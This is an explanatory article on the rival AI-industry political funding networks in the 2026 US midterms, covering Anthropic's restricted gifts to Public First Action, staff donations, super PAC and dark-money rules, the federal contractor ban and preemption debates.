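# Safety-focused AI labs as funders of pro-regulation political groups in the United States

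## The two funding networks and what they disagree about

In 2025 and 2026, people and companies in the artificial intelligence industry built two rival networks of political groups in the United States. Both spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, funded by investors and technology executives, wants one set of national rules for AI and has fought politicians who want stricter regulation. The Public First network campaigns for stricter rules and mostly defends the right of states to write their own. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as unusually concerned with the dangers of its own technology. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit that heads the network, on condition that none of it go toward influencing elections.

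People disagree about Anthropic's funding of a campaign to regulate its own industry. Some see a counterweight to the larger sums on the other side, and some see a firm buying rules that suit it. Others accept Anthropic's good faith but still think AI safety advocates should stay away from its money. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of American campaign finance law, because much of the argument depends on which account the money went into.

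### Super PACs, nonprofits and dark money

A super PAC is a political committee that may accept and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the form to *Citizens United* (2010), after which corporations and unions could spend unlimited amounts on elections. A super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance, but the same overview notes that the report need not reveal where the money originally came from.

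The gap exists because a super PAC's donor can be another organization. A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby, educate the public and do some election work without publishing its donors. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, such a group can run "issue ads" that praise or criticize a named candidate. As long as the ads avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat," the group has to file only an annual tax return showing the total it raised. It can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. "Dark money" is the usual term for election spending whose original donors stay hidden in this way. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accepts that a nonprofit may not need to disclose who funds its policy work, but objects when the nonprofit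 passes money to super PACs, which would otherwise have to name the people paying for their ads.

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, had raised $20.74 million by the end of September 2026, about $15.4 million of it from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The PAC's filings list Public First Action as a donor but don't show who gave Public First Action the money.

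### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the first big super PAC devoted to AI, launched in August 2025. Its year-end FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists very few donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on August 22, which the filing attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Three weeks later, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026.

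OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors to Leading the Future. The Los Angeles Times noted that the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, and that the AI companies on both sides insist they are independent of the political networks. Newspapers nonetheless tend to use shorthand, calling Leading the Future OpenAI's network and Public First Anthropic's.

The lead committee funds two party arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, which each received $5 million in December 2025. This split lets the same donors appeal to each party's voters in language that suits them. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," Donald Trump's movement, while an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican the network also supported,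 called him a "MAGA warrior." Another arm, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers in October 2026.

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) that operates alongside the super PACs. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on issue ads by the following spring. Leading the Future's filing shows that it gave the nonprofit only $500,000 in 2025, so unless the nonprofit spent far less than it intended, most of its money came from elsewhere. The Tech Oversight Project, a group hostile to the large technology companies, cited a WIRED investigation in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) and accused Build American AI of placing undisclosed ads with influencers on TikTok and Instagram.

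Leading the Future announced that it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the FEC, including about $210,000 in bank interest. Some news reports, including *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), mistakenly attributed the larger number to official filings. According to NOTUS, the $125 million is the network's own count and includes the affiliated super PACs and nonprofits.

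The affiliated super PACs account for very little of the gap. Beyond what the lead committee sent them, Think Big reported $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, and American Mission reported $250,000 from a company of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir. That leaves roughly $74 million that none of the three committees reported for the year. Some of it presumably went to nonprofits, and some may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid. The $25 million that arrived in February is consistent with unpaid pledges, but the filings don't show whether that is the explanation.

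### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had advised Fairshake. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge describes the method as building an enormous fund, using it to punish candidates who favor regulations the super PAC opposes, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

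This kind of spending has most of its influence in races where the group spends nothing. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill knows the fund exists, has seen it used against someone else, and has to consider the chance of being next. One or two conspicuous punishments are enough to deter legislators this way, and the ads don't need to mention the industry. The Los Angeles Times found that both AI networks mostly avoided the subject of AI in their ads.

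The super PAC Fairshake spent about $200 million, and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) credits it with a major law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency tied to the dollar. That may overstate its influence, since the same election also brought in a president friendly to crypto, but lawmakers still took the spending as a warning.

Leading the Future's spending follows the same pattern. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile from a project that tracks political money, reports $37.3 million in election spending across 50 races. Virtually all of the $8.2 million spent opposing candidates targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law. The rest supported candidates, with $18.8 million going to Republicans and $10.3 million to Democrats.

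### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded Public First Action in 2025 in response to Leading the Future. The network's lead super PAC registered with the FEC that December. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes Carson's description of the network's purpose, which responds directly to the Fairshake method: "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Carson's fund is supposed to protect these officials from any threat posed by Leading the Future's fund.

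Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that the newer network's structure closely resembles its rival's, with a lead committee, an arm for each party and a nonprofit. However, the nonprofit has a different position within the structure.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
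| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Late addition | Building the Future (first ads in October 2026) | none |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main path of election money | donors → lead super PAC → party arms | donors → nonprofit → party arms |
| Largest named donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit, not for elections |

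Leading the Future's large donations go to a super PAC, which has to name its donors, and its nonprofit is a secondary arm, though perhaps a large one. In the Public First network, the nonprofit is the parent. Defending Our Values had raised $8.41 million by the end of September 2026, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) traces about $7.9 million of it to Public First Action. The Public First network, which asks AI companies for more transparency, therefore runs its election money through the less transparent of the two arrangements.

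No lab besides Anthropic appears in public records as a corporate donor to the pro-regulation side, but individual employees of other labs have given. FEC data compiled by Transformer include $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee to the Public First super PAC, and $50,000 from an employee of Meta's AI lab to each of the party arms. Carson told CNBC that the group had also received money from staff at X, Elon Musk's company. Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that supported Bores, received the most money from one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee.

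These are personal gifts, but donor tables can make them look like company gifts. Citation Needed sorts donors by employer, so it lists the DeepMind employee's $250,000 under the company's name.

Public First Action said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given $20 million. Apart from a few million dollars in named gifts to the super PACs, the group has not identified who gave the other $60 million or so, and the unidentified money could include a hidden corporate gift.

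### The dispute over preemption

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, and states have been passing their own laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Two of the new laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, require large developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents.

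Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The stronger form is a *ceiling* and the weaker form is a *floor*. If Congress required companies to report an incident within thirty days and a state required it within three, a ceiling would void the state's deadline, while a floor would let it stand and override only weaker state requirements.

Attempts at the stronger form have had little success so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces these attempts from July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and that cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. The White House then asked Congress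 for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Neither the order nor the request is a statute, and critics such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argue that a president cannot cancel state law on his own.

The most serious bill is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its original form would have barred states from imposing new requirements on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, began changing that clause into a federal minimum that states could exceed. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

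The networks' positions are closer than their advertising suggests. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework," and he denied that it opposes state laws as such, pointing out that it supports the RAISE Act. It supports the final version, after Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to agree to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version, CNBC reports. Carson has fought preemption in Congress, but he told CNBC that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach," preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order." The networks disagree about how much a federal law must demand of developers before it can override state laws, and about who gets to regulate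 in the meantime.

The argument for one national rule is mostly about cost and conflicting requirements. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, gave the example of laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He thought small firms would suffer most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches while Congress does nothing, and objected that even a three-year ban on state action is "a lifetime in AI."

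Schruers has a point about AI law in general, but it is weaker for the narrow area the two networks care most about. The rules there bind only a handful of very large companies, and New York had already moved toward California's model. But that convergence depended on one governor's bargaining, and the next state has no obligation to follow.

### Actual and perceived independence

"Independence" can mean two things in arguments about this money. A family buying a house might receive a surveyor's report that the seller paid for. If the surveyor recorded every crack, the report has *actual* independence because the payment did not change it. The buyers may still discount it because they cannot tell whether the surveyor favored the seller, in which case it lacks *perceived* independence. A report can also have perceived but not actual independence, for example if the surveyor is secretly the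 seller's cousin and shades the findings, but the buyers trust the report fully.

An advocacy group's actual independence depends on whether a funder changes what the group says or does, including what it decides to leave alone. Its perceived independence depends on what voters, legislators and reporters believe about that. Evidence about one does not settle the other, and a remedy may help with only one of them. Keeping donors secret can protect a group's reputation until somebody asks who they are, and then damage it badly.

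Anthropic restricted what its gift may pay for, but outsiders have not always given it much credit for this. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz among donors who together gave over $180 million in what it calls "an open effort to elect candidates" who share their aims.

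## What Anthropic and its staff gave, and what the money could pay for

Anthropic's $40 million came out of company funds and went to a nonprofit. Chief executive Dario Amodei and five employees gave another $3.15 million of their own money to one of the network's super PACs. In April 2026, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that collects small sums from staff and passes them to candidates. Federal law bars Anthropic, as a government contractor, from paying for federal campaign ads, but its staff may pay for as many as they like.

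### Company money and personal money

Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action on February 12 and another $20 million in a second post on July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). The personal gifts appear in the Public First super PAC's report to the FEC for April through June, which lists each donor's employer.

| Date in 2026 | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Could it pay for election work? |
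|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20,000,000 | No |
| May 4 | Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| June 8 | Peter Lofgren | Public First super PAC | $999,900 | Yes |
| June 8 | Jan Leike | Public First super PAC | $400,000 | Yes |
| June 10 | Nicholas Joseph | Public First super PAC | $250,000 | Yes |
| June 11 | Shauna Kravec | Public First super PAC | $500,000 | Yes |
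| June 22 | Adam Jermyn | Public First super PAC | $5,000 | Yes |
| July 21 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20,000,000 | No |
| Days before November 3 | Anthropic | California Democratic committees and turnout groups | $900,000 | Yes, in California |

The five employees other than Amodei gave $2,154,900. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* correctly reported "more than $2 million" from five people, but other outlets printed different figures. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage, found totals between $1.26 million and $2.2 million. Its own count of four donors and $2,149,900 was also wrong, because its search missed Jermyn's $5,000.

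The lowest figure may come from skipping the second of the filing's three pages of donors. The gifts on the other two pages, excluding Amodei's, total $1,259,900. That sum would leave out three of the five Anthropic employees and wrongly include one donor each from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

People at Anthropic supplied more than 92 percent of what the super PAC took in that quarter, and the donors' names are public. The super PAC gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then supporting Alex Bores in New York, and bought no ads itself. It sent $2 million of that on June 12, the day after Kravec's gift.

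Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, puts all the employees' political gifts at $5.29 million by October. Besides the $3.15 million above, this includes:

- $790,000 to Dream NYC, the separate super PAC for Bores, all of it from a researcher named Daniel Ziegler, whom the tracker lists twice because some entries reverse his name
- $205,000 to the network's two party arms, nearly all of it from Leike
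- about $780,000 to the campaigns of seven Democrats, with the most going to Bores and to two other state legislators who had written AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado
- about $360,000 to AnthroPAC

A gift to a campaign is worth more to the candidate than the same sum in a super PAC, because the campaign decides how to spend it. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March, totaling more than $880,000 and averaging over $12,500 per donor. One person may give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so the average donor gave the equivalent of nearly two maximum gifts. Anthropic's spokesperson said that employees donate "as private citizens" and decide for themselves how to take part in politics.

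Anthropic's staff do not all give to the same side. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. The tracker's $5.29 million total for Anthropic staff includes neither gift, so the true figure is higher.

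AnthroPAC is a more ordinary operation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it registered on April 3 and that many large corporations have a PAC. Employees may each give up to $5,000 a year, and the law lets contractors run such a committee as long as its contributions don't include company money. According to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), it had raised $403,937 by mid-October. It gave $104,000 to Republican candidates, $94,250 to Democrats, and $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns.

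AnthroPAC gave most of its candidate money to sitting members of Congress, including the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and none to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel. Companies usually seek goodwill in both parties this way. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, concentrated their personal donations on a few candidates who had written AI laws.

The $900,000 for California was company money and went outside the Public First network. Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relays a New York Post report on a state filing, says $525,000 went to the state party, $150,000 to an independent turnout group, and $45,000 to each of five county organizations. A party spokeswoman said the money would "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot." Anthropic kept its Public First gifts out of elections but did not apply that rule to all its donations.

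### How the restriction became public

Anthropic's February post did not mention any restriction. The company described Public First Action as a bipartisan nonprofit that would educate the public about AI and promote safeguards. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side, and that there were few organized efforts to mobilize "people and politicians" who understood what was at stake. A reader could easily take this for an announcement of campaign funding.

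Most of the press treated the gift as help for congressional candidates. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* did so in Bloomberg that day. Public First Action encouraged this reading by announcing two ad campaigns at the same time. It would run ads for Blackburn, and Defending Our Values would run ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

The correction came two months later, and only because Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." Transformer's article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this restriction before, and that Transformer had made the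 same wrong assumption as Bloomberg and the Washington Post.

Transformer also argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First Action. A fund that protects politicians by its reputation benefits when people overestimate its size. Other donors could also be drawn in by the belief that a fast-growing AI company backed the election spending. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the mistaken coverage, though it was prominent and lasted two months.

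This silence makes them seem less candid, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic invented the restriction afterward. The contractor ban gave the company a strong reason to restrict the gift from the start, and a newspaper had raised the problem before the gift was made.

In April, the restriction covered "federal elections." In July, Anthropic wrote that neither donation could go toward influencing "the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office." Blackburn was running for a state office, so Anthropic's money could have paid for the Blackburn ads under the April wording, but not under the July wording if the ads were meant to help her win.

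No public evidence shows that Anthropic's money paid for those ads. The spokesperson may have given Transformer only the part of the terms that answered a question about federal law, or Anthropic and Public First Action may have tightened the terms later. Neither statement quotes the gift agreement, so outsiders can't tell which happened. Even the July wording does not rule out lobbying or ballot measure campaigns, since neither involves electing a candidate.

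### The ban on contributions by contractors

The law Transformer asked about, 52 U.S.C. 30119, forbids anyone who holds or is negotiating a federal contract from contributing, directly or indirectly, to a political party, committee or candidate. It is meant to stop companies from buying government work with campaign money, or appearing to. The ban applied to Anthropic because of its government work, which included a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, awarded in July 2025.

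A contractor could get around the ban by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which could pass the money to a super PAC without naming the contractor. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* pointed this out before Anthropic gave anything. When the newspaper asked, Carson and a spokesperson for the group would not commit to refusing Anthropic's money.

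Craig Holman, who works on campaign finance at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that this is illegal if the contractor earmarks the money for the super PAC, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way" when the contribution is indirect. None of his many complaints about such cases had led to enforcement. Contractors who break the rule openly also risk little. The FEC fined one firm, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC.

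Under ordinary circumstances, Anthropic could probably have given the money without conditions, let Public First Action decide how to use it, and faced little risk of a penalty. But Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the White House told federal agencies in February to drop Anthropic's models, and that the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A company in an open fight with the administration has good reason not to count on lenient enforcement. Restricting the gift was both the legally safe choice and a statement of principle, and the public record does not show which reason mattered more.

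The July wording went further than the ban required, because FEC rules exempt contributions connected with state and local elections. That exemption is presumably why Anthropic could give to California Democrats. A state party must keep such money separate from the account it uses for federal candidates.

Transformer's April report mentions no FEC complaint about the gift. This is weak evidence that none was filed, because the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes the case, although the people who file them often announce them. Because the gift was restricted, a complainant would have to show that Public First Action broke the terms, or that the terms allowed more than Anthropic claimed.

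In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Reuters' account of the risks covers the White House order, the Defense Department's designation and a set of export restrictions, but not donations. A prospectus does not have to list political gifts, so investors might learn little from it about the $40 million.

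### How a restricted gift can still help election work

Election work cannot be the "primary" activity of a 501(c)(4), but neither Congress nor the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has set an exact limit. According to Transformer, people usually take the rule to mean that political activity must stay below half of the group's spending, and a cautious group may have to stay well below that. Money restricted to other work can therefore affect elections indirectly, because it raises the group's total spending and so the amount it can spend on elections.

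Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million that it may spend on anything. Political work must stay under half of its total spending, so it can spend just under $20 million on politics and must spend the rest on education. Another donor then gives it $40 million for education only. If the nonprofit spends all $80 million, the limit on political work rises to just under $40 million. The new gift covers the education, so almost all of the unrestricted money can go to politics. The restricted gift roughly doubles the political budget, even though none of it is spent on elections.

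More generally, suppose the group spends all its money, of which *U* is unrestricted and *R* is restricted. Its political spending must stay below half the total, (*U* + *R*)/2, and cannot exceed *U*. Each restricted dollar therefore raises the ceiling by fifty cents until *R* equals *U*. After that, more restricted money makes no difference, because the group has no more unrestricted money to spend on politics.

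As a rough calculation from Public First Action's own figures, suppose it had $60 million in unrestricted money from other donors and $40 million from Anthropic. If it spent everything, its ceiling on election spending would be just under $30 million without Anthropic's gift and just under $50 million with it. The restricted gift could therefore have made room for up to $20 million more in election spending, paid for by other donors.

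Even if Anthropic had attached no conditions, the network could have spent just under $50 million out of $100 million on elections, because a 501(c)(4) has to spend more than half its money on other things. Anthropic's share could fill most of that requirement, so on these assumptions the restriction did not reduce the amount the network could spend on elections. After learning of the restriction, Transformer said the network might be a "paper tiger". That judgment would fit better if Anthropic could have given $40 million directly to a super PAC, which could have spent all of it on elections, but the contractor ban ruled that out.

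How much this mattered depends on whether Public First Action came near the ceiling. By the end of September, it had given about $24.3 million to its three super PACs, nearly all of it to the two party arms, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and the matching pages for the other committees. That is below the $30 million ceiling in the scenario without Anthropic. But the limit is calculated from what the group has spent, excluding money still in the bank. If the group had spent only $45 million by then, it would already have been over the limit without Anthropic's help.

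Even well below the ceiling, a restricted gift can free up other money. If Public First Action was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift let it spend $20 million of other donors' money on other things. The dates of Public First Action's transfers are consistent with this. Citation Needed lists only one transfer to the super PACs before Anthropic's gift, $50,000 in December 2025, and then $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, starting five days after the announcement. But the early primaries in Texas and North Carolina were only days away, so the group had a reason to move money then even without the gift.

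How the limit applies depends on which spending counts as political. Grants to super PACs clearly count. When a 501(c)(4) gives money to another organization for election work, the IRS treats the grant as the 501(c)(4)'s own political spending, which the group must report on its annual tax return. Public First Action therefore can't avoid the limit by having its super PACs buy the ads.

Ads that the nonprofit runs itself are harder to classify. In Revenue Ruling 2004-6, the IRS listed factors to weigh, none of which is decisive alone. An ad looks political if it names a candidate, runs close to an election, targets that candidate's voters, and covers an issue that separates the candidate from opponents. It looks like lobbying if it is about a specific bill, or names an official only as someone who can act on it.

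In the spring, Public First Action ran ads telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Transformer suggested that such an ad might not count as political because it doesn't directly tell people how to vote. Under the IRS test, however, an ad can count as political without doing so. The classification of this ad is arguable, because asking viewers to call a sitting congressman about policy suggests lobbying, but praising him in an election year suggests the ad is political.

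If the Gottheimer ads count as education under the IRS test, Anthropic's restricted gift might be able to pay for them directly, and the ads would also raise the ceiling on political spending. But the IRS test doesn't settle what Anthropic's agreement allows, because the agreement's phrase "influence the election" could be stricter or looser than the tax definition. Public First Action has not said who paid for the ads.

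### Anthropic's share of the network's income

The Public First network has published only a few fundraising totals. Combined with Anthropic's announcements, they show roughly how much the network depended on the company.

| Date in 2026 | Network's total, by its own account | From Anthropic | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | nearly $50 million | $20 million | about 40% |
| About June 20 | about $60 million | $20 million | about 33% |
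| June 30 | more than $80 million | $20 million | just under 25% |
| July 21 | more than $100 million (estimate) | $40 million | just under 40% |

Carson gave the February figure in an interview with the New York Times. The group's spokesperson later declined to clarify whether the figure covered the nonprofit, the super PACs or both, so 40 percent is a guess. The June figures are firmer. Axios reported that $20 million of the $80 million had come in over the previous ten days, and a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. The July estimate adds Anthropic's second gift to the June total. If other donors also gave money in those three weeks, Anthropic's share would be lower than the estimate.

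Counting the staff's gifts raises these shares a little. By October, Anthropic's staff had given about $3.36 million to the network's three super PACs. If they had given all of it by June 30, and the $80 million included the super PACs' own receipts, the company and its staff together would have given about 29 percent of that $80 million.

The super PACs alone had raised close to $30 million by the end of September, excluding transfers among themselves. Anthropic's restricted gifts should account for none of this, and its employees gave about 11 percent. Most of the rest came from Public First Action, whose donors other than Anthropic are mostly unknown. By the network's own numbers, Anthropic never supplied as much as half of the network's income, although it was probably the largest single donor.

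After the election, the network reported midterm spending of more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report. If all of that was election spending, none of it could have come from Anthropic's gifts, and the network must have raised at least $103 million in total. Anthropic's share would then be no more than 39 percent, close to the July estimate.

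But $63 million is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Jobs and Democracy, the larger of the two party arms, had reported only $18.49 million in spending on candidates by December 1. If all $63 million counted as political and only the $5 million or so in named gifts came from outside the nonprofit, Public First Action would have needed to spend more than $115 million overall to keep political spending under half of its total. It may have raised that much, but more likely the $63 million includes issue ads that the group treats as education, in which case Anthropic's money could have paid for some of them.

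The super PACs' post-election reports to the FEC, due on December 3, should show how much more Public First Action sent them in October and November. On December 2, Transformer's page for the Public First super PAC still had data only through September 30. The reports will name only Public First Action, a nonprofit, as the donor. The nonprofit's total income for 2026 will appear in a tax return that it probably won't have to file until well into 2027.

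## The case for lab money as a counterweight

People who defend the Public First network's funding usually point first to the money going to the other side. Anthropic wrote in February that large sums had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, and that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap." Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, told Transformer that he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can," and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him.

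Colin McGlynn, the AI policy adviser at the advocacy group Demand Progress Action, is more reluctant. "If I had my druthers, none of these PACs would exist," he said in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* But he doesn't expect the current Supreme Court to allow limits on such spending, so he prefers "some money on the side of being ready to regulate AI."

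Cohen and McGlynn defend donations to pro-regulation groups in general. If unopposed industry money frightens legislators, or a rival fund reassures them, that would justify donations from almost anyone. To justify donations from an AI company, supporters also need to show that few others could have paid, or that a company's support for regulating itself carries special weight.

### Unopposed money and frightened legislators

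The Fairshake method can work even though most voters want more AI regulation, because they may not base their votes on it. If nobody will spend money to defend a legislator against attack ads on other subjects, her safest choice is to avoid an AI bill, even if she and her voters both support it.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* gives the example of Katie Porter, a California congresswoman and critic of cryptocurrency who ran for the Senate in 2024. Fairshake spent $10 million on ads that accused her of mistreating her staff and didn't mention cryptocurrency. She came in third. The essay concedes that she might have lost anyway, but other candidates could see that they might face similar attacks if they criticized the industry.

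Before Anthropic had given anything, the blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a rival fund changes this calculation. Politicians face a hard choice when the voters are on one side and all the large donors are on the other, but they can go with the voters if there are large donors on both sides. The blogger also argued that the newer fund didn't need to match its opponent's spending, because the first money in a primary makes a candidate known, while later money is spent on the harder task of persuading people who already know the candidate. A fund with half as much money should therefore have more than half the influence.

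*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that legislators needed this protection. Fairshake's method worked because most voters paid no attention to cryptocurrency. Americans increasingly care about AI, so an attack by the AI industry can help its target, and Bores gained support after Leading the Future attacked him. If Piper is right, Leading the Future's threat might have failed even without organized opposition.

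The evidence on how much voters cared about AI is mixed. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) in June that he was not convinced "AI is a top priority for voters." In November exit polling, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That question combined AI with data centers, which had set off a separate backlash.

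Legislators deciding whether to sponsor AI bills in 2025 could not have known any of this, so although Piper's argument makes the rival fund look less essential, it doesn't show that they would have felt safe without one. The fight between the two funds may also have helped make voters care. Carson said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that he "would welcome another fight like Bores" because it had drawn attention to AI safety.

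Critics of money in politics have a different complaint, that a second fund doubles the problem. Campaign Legal Center counts both sides' donors as one small group buying influence over the rules for its own industry. Legislators with honest doubts about an AI bill now have a second fund to fear. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that whichever side wins will use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates."

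So far, the Public First network has spent most of its money supporting candidates. Of the $23.3 million in election spending that Citation Needed's tracker had counted for the network, about 4 percent went to opposing candidates, compared with about 22 percent for Leading the Future. That difference supports Carson's description of the network as protection, although supporting one candidate in a primary also hurts the others.

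Some opponents of Leading the Future have tried to weaken it without raising a rival fund. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by the organizers of a ChatGPT boycott, asks politicians to pledge to reject the super PAC's support and claims the backing of more than 50 grassroots groups. The pledge can make the industry's help embarrassing to accept, but it offers little protection to a politician the super PAC attacks, because a super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to run ads. McGlynn's reluctant position makes sense because, as long as the law allows unlimited spending, a candidate under attack needs somebody to pay for a response.

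### Reassurance and the "paper tiger" objection

A rival fund could protect many legislators while spending money on only a few, because it only has to pay when the industry attacks. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a one in five chance that the industry will target her if she sponsors a bill, and that an unanswered attack would defeat her half the time. She then sees a 10 percent risk of losing her seat over the bill. If she expects the fund to respond and thinks she would then lose only one time in five, the risk she sees falls to 4 percent. If the industry also expects a response and attacks half as often, it falls to 2 percent.

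This effect depends on what politicians believe about the fund. Astral Codex Ten urged readers to donate to Bores on the day he entered the race, partly because visible donations might "defuse people's worries" about supporting AI safety. The post by danieleth added that politicians had always known that AI companies could spend heavily, so they learned little from Leading the Future. A serious fund on the other side was more surprising, so it should change their expectations more.

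Transformer wrote that Anthropic's first gift probably gave politicians cover to support stronger rules while they thought it could fund election work. When the restriction on the gift became public in April 2026, the network's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. Transformer concluded that the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger."

Legislators who feel reassured because they misunderstand what the money can do will lose that reassurance when they learn the facts. The misunderstanding can also do lasting damage, because a legislator who took a risk expecting help that the money could not provide has reason to doubt the group's next promise.

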